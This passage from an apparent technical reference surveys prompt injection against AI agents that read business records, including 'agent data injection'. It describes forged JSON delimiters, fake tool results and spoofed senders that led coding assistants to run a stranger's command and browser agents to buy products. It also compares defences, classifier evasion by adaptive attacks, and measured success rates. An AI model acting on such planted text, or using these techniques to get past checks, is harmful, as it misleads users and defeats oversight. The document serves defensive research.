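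Salesforce had restricted where data could be sent, but its list of permitted addresses still included a domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could register that domain and use it to collect the data. The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on, and received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by September 8, Salesforce had secured the expired domain and started to block agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Customers were also advised to check their existing leads for unusual submissions, since hostile text could already have been in the database.

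The fix blocked the route for sending data out, but attackers could still submit instructions through the forms because agents had to read what people wrote in them. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that another company, Capsule Security, had found new data leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft patched those too.

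### How often applicants try

Most of these cases are demonstrations, so they don't show how many ordinary people would attempt an attack. The best figures come from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software could extract but a person could not see (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their program first checked the page for signs of concealment, then used a language model to judge whether the hidden text was an attempt to manipulate screening.

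The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The researchers call this a lower bound because the program may miss some cases, but their manual checks suggest that about one in seven flagged résumés was a false alarm, which would lower the figure to roughly 0.9%.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection, which differs from agent data injection. Hidden commands appeared in only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400.

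Some applicants hid text in their résumés before AI screening, probably to influence keyword searches. From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in the longer-running of the two datasets had hidden text. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned to look for hidden text.

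They also suggest a reason for the preference for false facts, and it applies to any system that turns documents into records. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A command may be lost at that stage because it fits no field, but an invented skill goes into the skills field and looks like the others.

General-purpose detectors performed poorly in a test on 10,000 résumés that included 100 confirmed cases. Two found only 5% and 7% of the cases. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its warnings were correct. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text worked much better, but this method cannot detect false statements printed visibly on the page.

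*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found in experiments that hidden text could improve a candidate's rank among similar applicants when few others used it, but did not measure whether it got anyone hired. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage almost disappeared once about 80% of the résumés contained injections, because they no longer distinguished one candidate from another. Lenders can't count on this loss of advantage, since they can approve many applicants at once.

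If loan applicants hid text at the rate found in résumés, nearly every attempt would have to produce a wrong approval to reach the 1% assumed in PIBench's loss estimate. Loan applicants may behave differently, because they have more money at stake and could face prosecution for fraud. No comparable count of loan files is public.

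## Can text in one field pass for another field or record?

Text in one field can pass for another field or record, at least in JSON records and web pages. In agent data injection, a term Choi and colleagues introduced in July 2026, text from an untrusted field passes for something the system itself recorded, such as the sender of a message or a separate record. In their main test, such attacks succeeded about half the time against an agent that resisted almost every ordinary instruction injection. The applicants who hid invented skills in their résumés, by contrast, still presented those skills as their own claims.

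### Trusted and untrusted data

Choi and colleagues divide the data an agent reads into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data (D_T) comes from the tool or the agent itself. In an email, it includes all field names, along with the sender's address and the message identifier, which the mail service supplies. Untrusted data (D_U) is anything an outsider can control, such as the subject line and the body.

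The division between trusted and untrusted fields does not match the one between coded fields and free text. In the invented shipment record, the identifier is trusted if the freight company's own software assigned it, and the remark is untrusted. The gross weight is also untrusted if the shipper declared it, even though a validator has confirmed that it is a number.

With I for the instructions and A for the attacker's text, instruction injection becomes:

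LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (D_T, D_U))

Agent data injection has the same left side and a different right side:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + A, D_U))

In both attacks, the outsider can write only in an untrusted field. In agent data injection, the model responds almost as it would if the outsider's text were trusted data, so the agent continues with the user's task but uses a false value. For example, if a clerk asks an assistant to arrange delivery to the consignee, the assistant arranges delivery to a consignee named only in the remark.

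Most defences protect the boundary between instructions and data. Agent data injection crosses a boundary within the data, which those defences leave open.

### Why a model misreads boundaries that a parser reads correctly

Structured data uses delimiters, marks that separate one piece of data from the next. An agent's input has them between fields, between records, and between the results of different tool calls. Choi and colleagues imitated all three kinds. In freight data, part of a remark could pass for the consignee field, a second shipment, or the result of a customs check that never took place.

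Programs that write JSON escape, or mark, any character inside a value that could be mistaken for a delimiter, and the parser follows an exact rule that keeps the character in the value. Even if the remark in a shipment record looks just like a second record, the parser returns one shipment with a long remark.

A model has no such rule. It receives the escaped characters as tokens and infers from the surrounding text where a value probably ends. If part of the remark looks like a new record, the model may treat it as one, even though the escaping is intact and the file is valid. Choi and colleagues call this probabilistic delimiter injection. SQL injection needs the exact character the database recognises, but an approximation may work on a model. The researchers tried five imitations of JSON's delimiters on GPT-5.2, some quite unlike the real ones, and the success rate stayed between 35.8%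 and 43.3%, so a filter that removed one particular character would achieve little.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for a related error, in which a model mistakes text from a tool for a user message. A model could identify every speaker correctly from the special tokens that mark each message, because ordinary text cannot produce them. But in ordinary conversations, looser cues such as style, or anything resembling a message boundary, work almost as well, so training gives the model little reason to learn to rely only on the tokens.

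The same explanation may apply to fields, though Edelman and colleagues did not test it on them. A model reading a record has weaker cues to where a field ends, because JSON's delimiters are ordinary characters and no special token marks the end of the remark.

### The test on models alone

Choi and colleagues first asked models questions about tool results, without giving them any tools. The benchmark has 157 cases: 112 use JSON and 45 use a text version of a web page. The JSON cases contain emails, calendar entries, file lists, academic paper reviews, and GitHub discussions. Most of this data came from real services, with personal information removed.

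Some questions asked for a single value, such as the author of the first comment. Others concerned the whole result, such as the number of events in a calendar. An attack succeeded if the model returned the planted data. The table shows attack success rates next to benign utility, which here means the share of questions the model answered correctly without an attack:

| Model | Benign utility, JSON | Attack success, JSON | Benign utility, web page | Attack success, web page |
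|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.0% | 40.3% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% | 97.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% | 97.8% | 93.3% |

All six models date from the second half of 2025. On JSON, Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more resistant than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but the larger OpenAI and Anthropic models did about as well as the smaller ones. On web pages, the rates ranged from a third of attempts to all of them. The two formats are hard to compare because the JSON was escaped and the web page text was not, as is usual in real web agents.

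The web figures are also less precise. The published percentages are consistent with 67 attack attempts per model on JSON but perhaps as few as 15 on web pages, where the result of one attempt would change the rate by almost seven points.

### Attacks on working products

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated agent data injection against products that people use. In an online shop, the agent mistook text in a product review for a button on the page. The user had asked only for a summary of the reviews, but the agent pressed the real button that bought the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three numbered the items on a page in order, so an attacker could predict each button's number. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives items random identifiers.

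Three coding assistants, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, made a similar mistake about authorship. When a developer asked for the fix recommended by a project's maintainer, the assistant mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer.

In another attack on the same assistants, the attacker made the description of a proposed code change look like the result of a tool call. Acting as if it had already inspected the code, the assistant approved a malicious change it had never read. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, lists fake tool results as a type of "structural spoofing". A fake tool result is more serious than a false field because it can replace a safety check. A freight assistant with the same weakness might release goods based on a customs lookup it never made.

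Asking the user for permission gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not say which button it would click. Claude Code showed the command it proposed to run but repeated the attacker's lie that the maintainer had suggested it. A reviewer would have had to open the original discussion to find the real author.

ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, also named the wrong sender for a message. Of the demonstrations, this is the closest to office records, because many companies decide how to handle a request based on who sent it.

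Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors before submitting their paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them, while Nanobrowser had not replied. The paper describes no fixes, so customers cannot tell from an acknowledgement whether a current version is safe.

### The test on agents with defences

For their second test, Choi and colleagues modified AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents complete simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks while reading hostile text. They converted the tool results to JSON, kept 96 of the ordinary tasks, and added 108 agent data injections to the benchmark's 935 instruction injections. Every agent ran on GPT-5.2.

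Without any added defence, 0.2% of the instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the agent data injections. The model's training had made it resistant to the older instruction attacks but not to false data.

The 0.2% applies only to AgentDojo's existing attacks, so GPT-5.2 may still obey other injected instructions. Edelman and colleagues tested newer models on AgentDojo's office tasks, using tool results that imitated a new message from the user. GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's task in 47.8% of attempts, almost as often as when the user really asked for it (49.8%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 28.6% when the user asked. This report classes the attack as instruction injection because the model obeys the text, but it depends on the same kind of false boundary. They did not escape the attack text, so a system that escapes it might resist the attack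 better.

Choi and colleagues then added defences to the GPT-5.2 agent one at a time:

| Defence | How it works | Agent data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's training only | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
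| Random field names | Real field names carry an unpredictable suffix | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | A separate model without tools reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | The same, with data flow tracking | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tools and values the agent may use | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Data flow tracking that also covers indirect influence | 0.0% |

The classifier flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 agent data injections. It checks for instructions to a model, and an agent data injection such as a false sender name contains none.

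AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the planted data as the problem in only one of those 14. The other 13 warnings gave unrelated reasons, which could have misled a reviewer. Comparing actions with the request does little to catch these attacks because the actions match the request. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the user's intended steps exactly and still send a bank transfer to an account the attacker chose. A fixed plan has the same weakness because it usually leaves values like the account number to be filled in later.

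CaMeL's separate reading model could not call tools, but it could still extract the wrong value and pass it on. The normal version should have prevented more of this by tracking where values came from. Choi and colleagues found that this version lost the origin labels when the reading model extracted a value. They attributed this to a programming error and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well that version would work with correct labels.

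Strict tracking stopped every attack but cut benign utility from 86.5% without a defence to 36.5%, or from 83 to 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks. A company would be unlikely to deploy an assistant that failed almost two thirds of its ordinary tasks. Progent kept benign utility at 81.4% and random field names kept it at 83.3%, but each still let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

### Random field names and the false item in a list

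For each request, software adds a new, unpredictable suffix to every real field name before the model sees the record. A prompt tells the model to trust only fields that carry that suffix. An attacker who wrote a remark before the request could not have known the suffix.

In the test on models alone, the defence reduced attack success on JSON to between 0% and 3.0%. Benign utility hardly changed for the OpenAI and Google models, but it fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choi and colleagues also tested what would happen if an attacker guessed the suffix. On web pages, where random identifiers replaced the item numbers, a correct guess brought attack success back to between 60% and 100%. On JSON it stayed at 3.0% or below, so secrecy was probably not the only reason the defence worked there. The added prompt may also have made the models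 more resistant to the attack.

Agents did worse, with 28.7% of attacks still succeeding. The successful attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. Suppose a clerk asks for the total weight of 12 shipments, and text in one remark passes for a thirteenth. The false shipment lacks the suffix, but the model adds up everything that resembles a shipment's weight rather than looking up one particular field. The suffix helps much more when the clerk asks for the consignee of shipment 20417, because the model then has to find a specific field and can compare names.

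Ordinary software would avoid the error by parsing the records and adding the 12 weights. Parsing with code can also improve accuracy when there is no attacker. *Less Is More* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that wrote code to parse JSON outperformed models that read it directly by 3% to 50%.

### Why stripping punctuation is a poor substitute

If escaping fails, a developer might instead delete anything in an untrusted field that could look like a delimiter. Since models accept many approximations, the software has to remove many kinds of punctuation. Choi and colleagues tried this in the test on models alone:

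| Format | Attack success before | Attack success after | Benign utility before | Benign utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 31.3–43.3% | 0.0–3.0% | 81.2–84.8% | 67.9–72.3% |
| Web page | 33.3–100.0% | 0.0–26.7% | 97.8–100.0% | 67.2–80.6% |

Removing punctuation from untrusted fields mostly stopped the attacks, but it also prevented many correct answers, because it corrupts legitimate values such as web addresses and file paths. Industry records would probably be damaged in the same way. Goods descriptions use punctuation in sizes and part numbers. Clinical notes use it in test results and doses, and a corrupted dose could be more dangerous than the attack the filter was meant to stop.

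Stripping punctuation may still work for a field that does not need it, such as a short name, but it cannot be a general rule for notes and remarks.

### Later tests with false claims

Choi and colleagues published their benchmark, but no independent team is known to have repeated these tests. The closest later work is *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon. It supports the wider point that false data can get past defences designed to stop commands, but its attacks do not forge field boundaries.

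The Amazon benchmark defines text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In one case, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, while the shop's order record allows $899.99. The buyer may describe the damage but may not set the refund. Under this definition, the false exchange rate in ShiftMag's price list was also an attack, because a supplier has no right to set exchange rates.

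Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases and varied the false claim while keeping the harmful result the same. Some attacks were direct demands that stated what the agent should do, while others misstated a rule, a consequence or the current facts. Across five models, 17.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of direct demands from 15.0% to 2.4%, but cut the rate for false statements about current facts only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

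Progent had more than halved the success rate in Choi and colleagues' test, but it made little difference here, where 15.4% of attacks succeeded. The attacks used tools that the task required and changed only a value, such as an amount, that the agent had to look up as it worked. Progent's rules rarely specified what that value should be. CaMeL again gave the strongest protection and the lowest utility. With it, 1.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

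Every request in this benchmark named the record or procedure that determined the correct answer. An employee who asks for "the right refund" without naming the order record gives the model less help, so injections could succeed more often in an office than in the benchmark.

### What carries over to FHIR, EDI and spreadsheets

Neither team tested a FHIR resource, an EDI message, a shipping document or a spreadsheet. The mechanism could apply to any format in which a model reads trusted and untrusted values together, but the success rates can't be assumed to hold in other formats because they depend on the model, the question and how the software lays out the record.

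FHIR is the nearest match to the JSON tests. An assistant might treat a physician's note differently from a patient's. If text within a note passed for a separate note by someone else, that distinction would fail. The receiving software could add random field names to FHIR's JSON without changing the stored record. But random names help least with questions about whole lists, such as all the drugs a patient takes, and many clinical questions are of this kind. Changing FHIR's standard names might also make a model less accurate, and nobody has measured by how much.

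The defence also depends on how the data is serialised. Choi and colleagues note that it cannot protect unstructured formats, and a clinical narrative like Pator's has no field names to randomise.

EDI differs more from the tested data because X12 and EDIFACT identify most values by their position in a segment, so a raw message has few names to which software could add a suffix. A company could first parse the message into named fields. It would need to do this anyway to get exact boundaries, since a model reading the raw message has to infer them. Short fields may leave less room for a forged record, but, as with payment references, a length limit is weak protection. Electronic bills of lading in DCSA's JSON format are closer to the tested data because they place the shipper's description of the goods beside values that the carrier supplies.

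An attacker also has to know how the record will look to the model. The FHIR and EDI standards are public, but each hospital or company can serialise its records differently, and an outsider may never see the result. This may hinder some attackers, but Choi and colleagues recovered the layout used by every agent they examined, including layouts built on the vendors' own servers. A company should therefore not count on keeping its layout secret.

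In many spreadsheets, an attacker does not need to forge a field boundary. A supplier who prepares the whole file can put a false figure directly in the relevant column. The distinction between trusted and untrusted fields matters when a company exports its own records to a spreadsheet, with staff decisions in one column and customers' comments in another. Adding a random suffix to the column names would not mark the values in each row, because a CSV file names its columns only once, at the top. Software would have to attach the names to every value before the model read them.

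## How much can parsing and validation remove?

Parsing and validation can keep all hostile text from a model if the task needs only coded fields. If the task needs free text, a receiving system can shorten it, clean it or reduce it to a few simple values, but each of these steps also removes information that people use. None of these methods, including parsing and validation, can show that a value is true.

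### Checking values and dropping fields

Schema validation keeps sentences out of coded fields, which matters most for spreadsheets and for records that software has extracted from PDFs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that input checks can flag data that violates a schema or has an unexpected encoding, but that an attack may also be in an ordinary field or come from a source the company normally trusts. Strict validation also rejects some genuine records, such as one where a supplier typed "about 1,200" in the weight column, and someone then has to correct them.

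Checking a code against its official list stops invented codes and lets software replace the sender's wording with the list's. For the clopidogrel prescription, the software could look up the drug's name in RxNorm and discard the text beside the code, which removes a free-text field without losing the name. However, this also discards any detail the sender added and makes it harder to notice when the sender entered the wrong code beside the right name. An outdated list will also reject valid new codes.

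The strongest step is to pass on only the fields the task needs. Suppose a clerk asks which shipments need a special inspection, and the answer depends only on weight and tariff code. The model then needs only this part of the shipment record:

```
{"gross_weight_kg": 1240, "tariff_code": "841370"}
```

A hostile remark cannot affect the answer because the model never receives it. But if the clerk asks for an unloading plan, the same selection would also remove the instructions to keep the crate upright and call the dock, so the plan would be wrong.

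Ordinary software should select the fields, using a fixed list for each task, because a model that reads the whole record to decide what is relevant has already read any hostile text in it. Even careful selection leaves some text in place. Kearns's redesigned hospital application kept the clinician's notes, and most planted false diagnoses still worked.

### How much a field can carry

One way to compare fields is by how much information an attacker could put in them. A field with N possible values can carry log₂ N bits:

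| Field | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Customs clearance, yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Delivery date within one year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| Tariff code from a list of 5,000 | 5,000 | 12.3 bits |
| Weight in whole kilograms, up to 100,000 | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| Remark of 500 characters | 95 choices for each character | Up to 3,285 bits |

The last figure counts only the 95 printable characters of basic English text. Real remarks carry much less information, because most combinations of those characters are nonsense, but 500 characters is still about 80 words, enough for a full instruction.

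*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the same ordering in its security rules, ranking a yes/no value below an entry from a fixed list, and both below text. A company can then let an untrusted yes/no answer influence an important action, since the outsider contributes at most one bit, and still keep untrusted text out of that action.

These limits hold only if the schema also restricts how many values a record may contain. A list of 300 tariff codes has more capacity than the 500-character remark. Numbers need a permitted range for the same reason. Capacity also does not measure harm, because a single bit is enough to approve a loan.

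Length limits reduce how much information a text field can carry, but they do not remove the risk. A 35-character field can still carry up to 230 bits, and the 140-character limit on payment references did not protect the business bank. Truncating text can also be dangerous, because shortening "Stack only if empty" to "Stack" turns a warning into permission. It is safer to hold an overlong record for a person to check.

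### Removing hidden text

Some characters are invisible, so a field can contain text that staff cannot see. Removing these characters prevents this, but it does not stop instructions written in visible text. It can also damage legitimate text in languages such as Persian and Hindi, where some invisible characters control how letters join. A company that trades in those languages needs a list of permitted characters rather than a blanket ban.

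*ResumeShield* (2026) measured how well cleaning text stops injections, using 104 test résumés, 72 of which contained injections. Every concealment technique worked against the unprotected screening system. Removing phrases that looked like instructions cut the attack success rate to 61%, and stripping markup cut it to 33%. All three of the system's filters still let 17% of attacks through when they were the only defence.

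For PDFs and web pages, software can compare the extracted text with what a person would see. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this in four steps:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and searches each one for passages that resemble known instructions to an AI.
2. It makes an image of the small part of the page where a suspicious block should appear.
3. It uses text recognition to read that image.
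4. It reports suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the image.

The comparison requires no knowledge of how the text was hidden. Murray made 26 test documents using nine ways of hiding text, and the tool found the hidden instructions in all of them. It raised a false alarm on about one in 1,100 real documents.

The tool compares only text that looks like an instruction, so it could miss a hidden false price or invented skill. Zhang and colleagues found far more hidden content of this kind than hidden commands in real résumés. The comparison also misses instructions printed visibly on the page. It should raise few false alarms on scanned invoices, because their invisible text layer normally matches the image. FHIR records and EDI messages have no page to compare with, so a hospital or company would have to compare what its own screens show with what its software sends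 to the model.

### A valid value can still be false

A gross weight of 1,240 kg passes every check above even if the crate weighs 2,100 kg. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) acknowledges this limit in the defence it proposes, in which a separate model reads each piece of untrusted content and returns values of a fixed type. An attacker can still make that model return a wrong value of the right type. The harm is greatest when the agent must choose among several items, because a wrong value may lead it to act on the attacker's item.

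Other defences have the same weakness. *CounterSteer* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity to suppress injections. It reports that none of the defences it measured at the time of use fully stopped attackers from changing a value in a legitimate action. An attacker who could try up to 48 variants succeeded against CounterSteer itself in 13 of 18 cases.

The remedy is to compare the value with a source the attacker can't change, such as the warehouse's scale or the company's customer database. Forbidding the risky action is a poor substitute. When Shayoni and colleagues blocked the tool that changes network equipment, 5% of attacks still led to another unsafe action, and the agent could no longer make any of the approved changes.

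### Passing only simple values between models

An unloading assistant needs the remark, but the model that acts on it does not have to read the original words. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) divide the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions. It passes only numbers, yes/no values and entries from a fixed list to a privileged model, which chooses the actions. Each application's designers write that list in advance and cap the number of values.

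For the shipment, the quarantined model could return two yes/no values: whether to keep the crate upright and whether to call before unloading. The planner would receive 2 bits instead of a sentence. A hostile remark could make either value wrong, but it could not give the planner a new instruction. The design would lose any handling request that has no field, such as a warning about a damaged corner.

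Jacob and colleagues tested three agents with and without this separation. The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, and software took the median of each score. The calendar agent received a list of proposed time slots. The programming agent received the type of bug and its possible locations in the code.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, separated design | Attack success, ordinary design | Attack success, separated design |
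|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded, because the design keeps the attacker's sentences from reaching the model that acts. The result is therefore stronger evidence than one fixed attack per test would normally provide. How much the restriction hurt performance depended on the task. A few values were enough to choose a product or a meeting time, but the fixed fields could not express the explanations in bug reports.

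The business records in this reference fall between these cases. A bill of lading already has fields for many facts, while a physician's narrative may have as little fixed structure as a bug report. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find suitable fields for bugs. A company would have to repeat that work for each kind of task, pay for a second model, and still deal with false values. In the shopping test, for instance, someone who wrote most of a product's reviews could shift the median score without injecting a command.

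### Extracting only the needed values

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, observe that tools often return much more than an agent needs. An agent looking up an email address may receive a whole contact record, including a description and comments. Before each lookup, their system prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its format, and the limits it should satisfy, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the lookup, a model extracts only the data that fits.

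This works poorly when the user needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. A second module therefore gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module uses a model to remove the passage that caused the call.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and three types of attack. Their headline average of 0.00% to 0.34% for the two modules together includes runs without any attack, so the results for the strongest attack are more informative:

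| Model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, extraction only | Benign utility, both modules | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The attacks almost disappeared, but Qwen3-32B also lost nearly half of the tasks it could do before. The second module caused much of that loss because it misclassified normal data as a trigger and deleted it. For the same reason, it could delete a shipment remark that asks someone to call the dock. Giving the extraction step the full conversation raised Qwen's benign utility from 63.9% to 72.2% without the second module, but lowered Llama's from 38.1% to 25.8%.

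Despite its name, this system uses a language model rather than a conventional parser to extract data, so the model has to read the hostile text. For JSON or EDI, ordinary software can extract a named or numbered field by exact rules. This requires few resources and avoids the forged records that Choi and colleagues used. Extraction by a model is more useful for emails and PDFs, which have no such fields.

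Yu and colleagues identify false values as the main gap in the defence. For example, if a user asks to pay a doctor and the attacker has supplied a false address for that doctor, the address has the right format and the agent uses the intended tool. They did not test attackers who adapted to the defence.

### Filters on tool inputs and outputs

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) place a language model on each side of the agent's tools. One model, the input filter, removes private information that a tool call does not need. For example, if a freight assistant emails a carrier about a delivery, the filter should remove the customer's contract terms. The other model, the output filter, uses the user's request to rewrite each tool result without anything that looks like an injection.

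With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the two filters had very different effects:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Input filter | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Output filter | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 0.0% |

The output filter stopped every attack by itself, so adding the input filter only reduced utility in this test. The input filter may still be worthwhile where data theft is the main concern, since it limits what data can leave even if an injection gets through. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the output filter and traced only two to text the filter had removed. They attributed the rest to the agent's mistakes.

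The attack success rate was no longer zero in a harder test on the office-chat tasks. The researchers first used existing attacks, then text disguised as trusted metadata, and finally a model that revised its attacks for up to ten rounds with knowledge of the defence. Together, the three stages succeeded in 30.0% of cases against the output filter and 75.5% against an earlier defence that uses a model to find and delete injected passages.

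Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks that most of these defences rely on. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the user's task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When the researchers removed this step, attack success without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A low score on one of these benchmarks may therefore be due as much to the benchmark's design as to the defence.

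### Classifiers that look for hostile text

A classifier is a small model that scores each piece of incoming text and blocks it if the score is too high. It is the easiest of these defences to install because it requires no change to the agent. The most relevant comparison, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), tests 15 classifiers on the kind of structured text that agents receive.

Liu ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo and τ-bench task without a language model, which gave a set of results known to be harmless. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline with JSON databases. Liu then added published attacks, which in τ-bench were placed in product names, a field similar to the goods descriptions in shipping documents. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers.

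The table gives false alarms at each classifier's normal setting. To measure the share of attacks caught, Liu adjusted each classifier to flag 1% of harmless text.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
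| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose a classifier by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost none of the AgentDojo attacks at the same false alarm rate. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. Horizon-Labs had trained on text that resembled agents' tool results, and Liu found no overlap between the training sources he could check and the benchmarks' attacks. The form of the training text mattered more than familiarity with particular attacks, so a classifier that works on emails may fail on EDI, and no published test covers EDI or FHIR.

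False alarms add up because a task usually involves several lookups. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged result was a message confirming a password change. Field names contributed to the false alarms. When Liu passed only the values, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7% in one test, and the number of attacks it caught barely changed. A company should therefore compare screening values alone with screening whole records, although screening values alone did not make PIGuard effective at a 1% false alarm rate.

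Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose a company screens 10,000 records a day, 10 of them hostile. A classifier that performed as well as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo would catch about 8 of those and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only one alarm in 13 would be real.

Ordinary business wording can increase false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 F1 on text like its training data but blocked about a third of harmless public text on security topics. A simpler classifier wrongly flagged 25% of harmless legal text. No classifier they trained, at any setting, kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false alarms on the public security text to 10%. They chose this text because it is difficult to classify, so these rates do not predict how often a classifier would flag typical invoices.

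*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved text, mostly in text with wording such as a manual's description of system commands. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example of a filter deleting ordinary cooking steps from a recipe. PIBench's harmless loan applications caused no false alarms, but that benchmark tested the agents' own judgment, not a separate classifier.

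Attackers who adapt can defeat most classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an automated attack that used the classifier's score on each attempt to revise its text. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office messages, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block more genuine messages.

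An outsider who fills in a shipping form may never see a classifier's score. *CausalArmor* (2026) tested PIGuard against attackers who could read the conversation and change the database, and found that it cut their success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 5.6%. Those attackers fitted their text to the conversation rather than to the classifier's score, which may explain the better result. However, PIGuard also reduced benign utility from 73.6% to 55.1%.

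Training a classifier against adaptive attacks may help. *WARD* (2026) describes a classifier for web agents that still caught nearly all attacks aimed at the classifier itself, while existing classifiers missed many more. Those results come from its developers and concern web pages. A company could reasonably use a classifier to block crude attacks on its free-text fields, but not as its only defence.

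## Do signatures, labels and tracking of origin help?

Signatures, labels and tracking of origin help show where the data in a record came from, but none of them can establish that a value is true. A signature identifies the organisation that sent the record. Provenance records and labels can identify who wrote each field, if somebody fills them in. Data flow tracking attaches an origin label to each value and checks the label before an action uses the value, which limits which actions a stranger's text can influence.

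### Who sent the record

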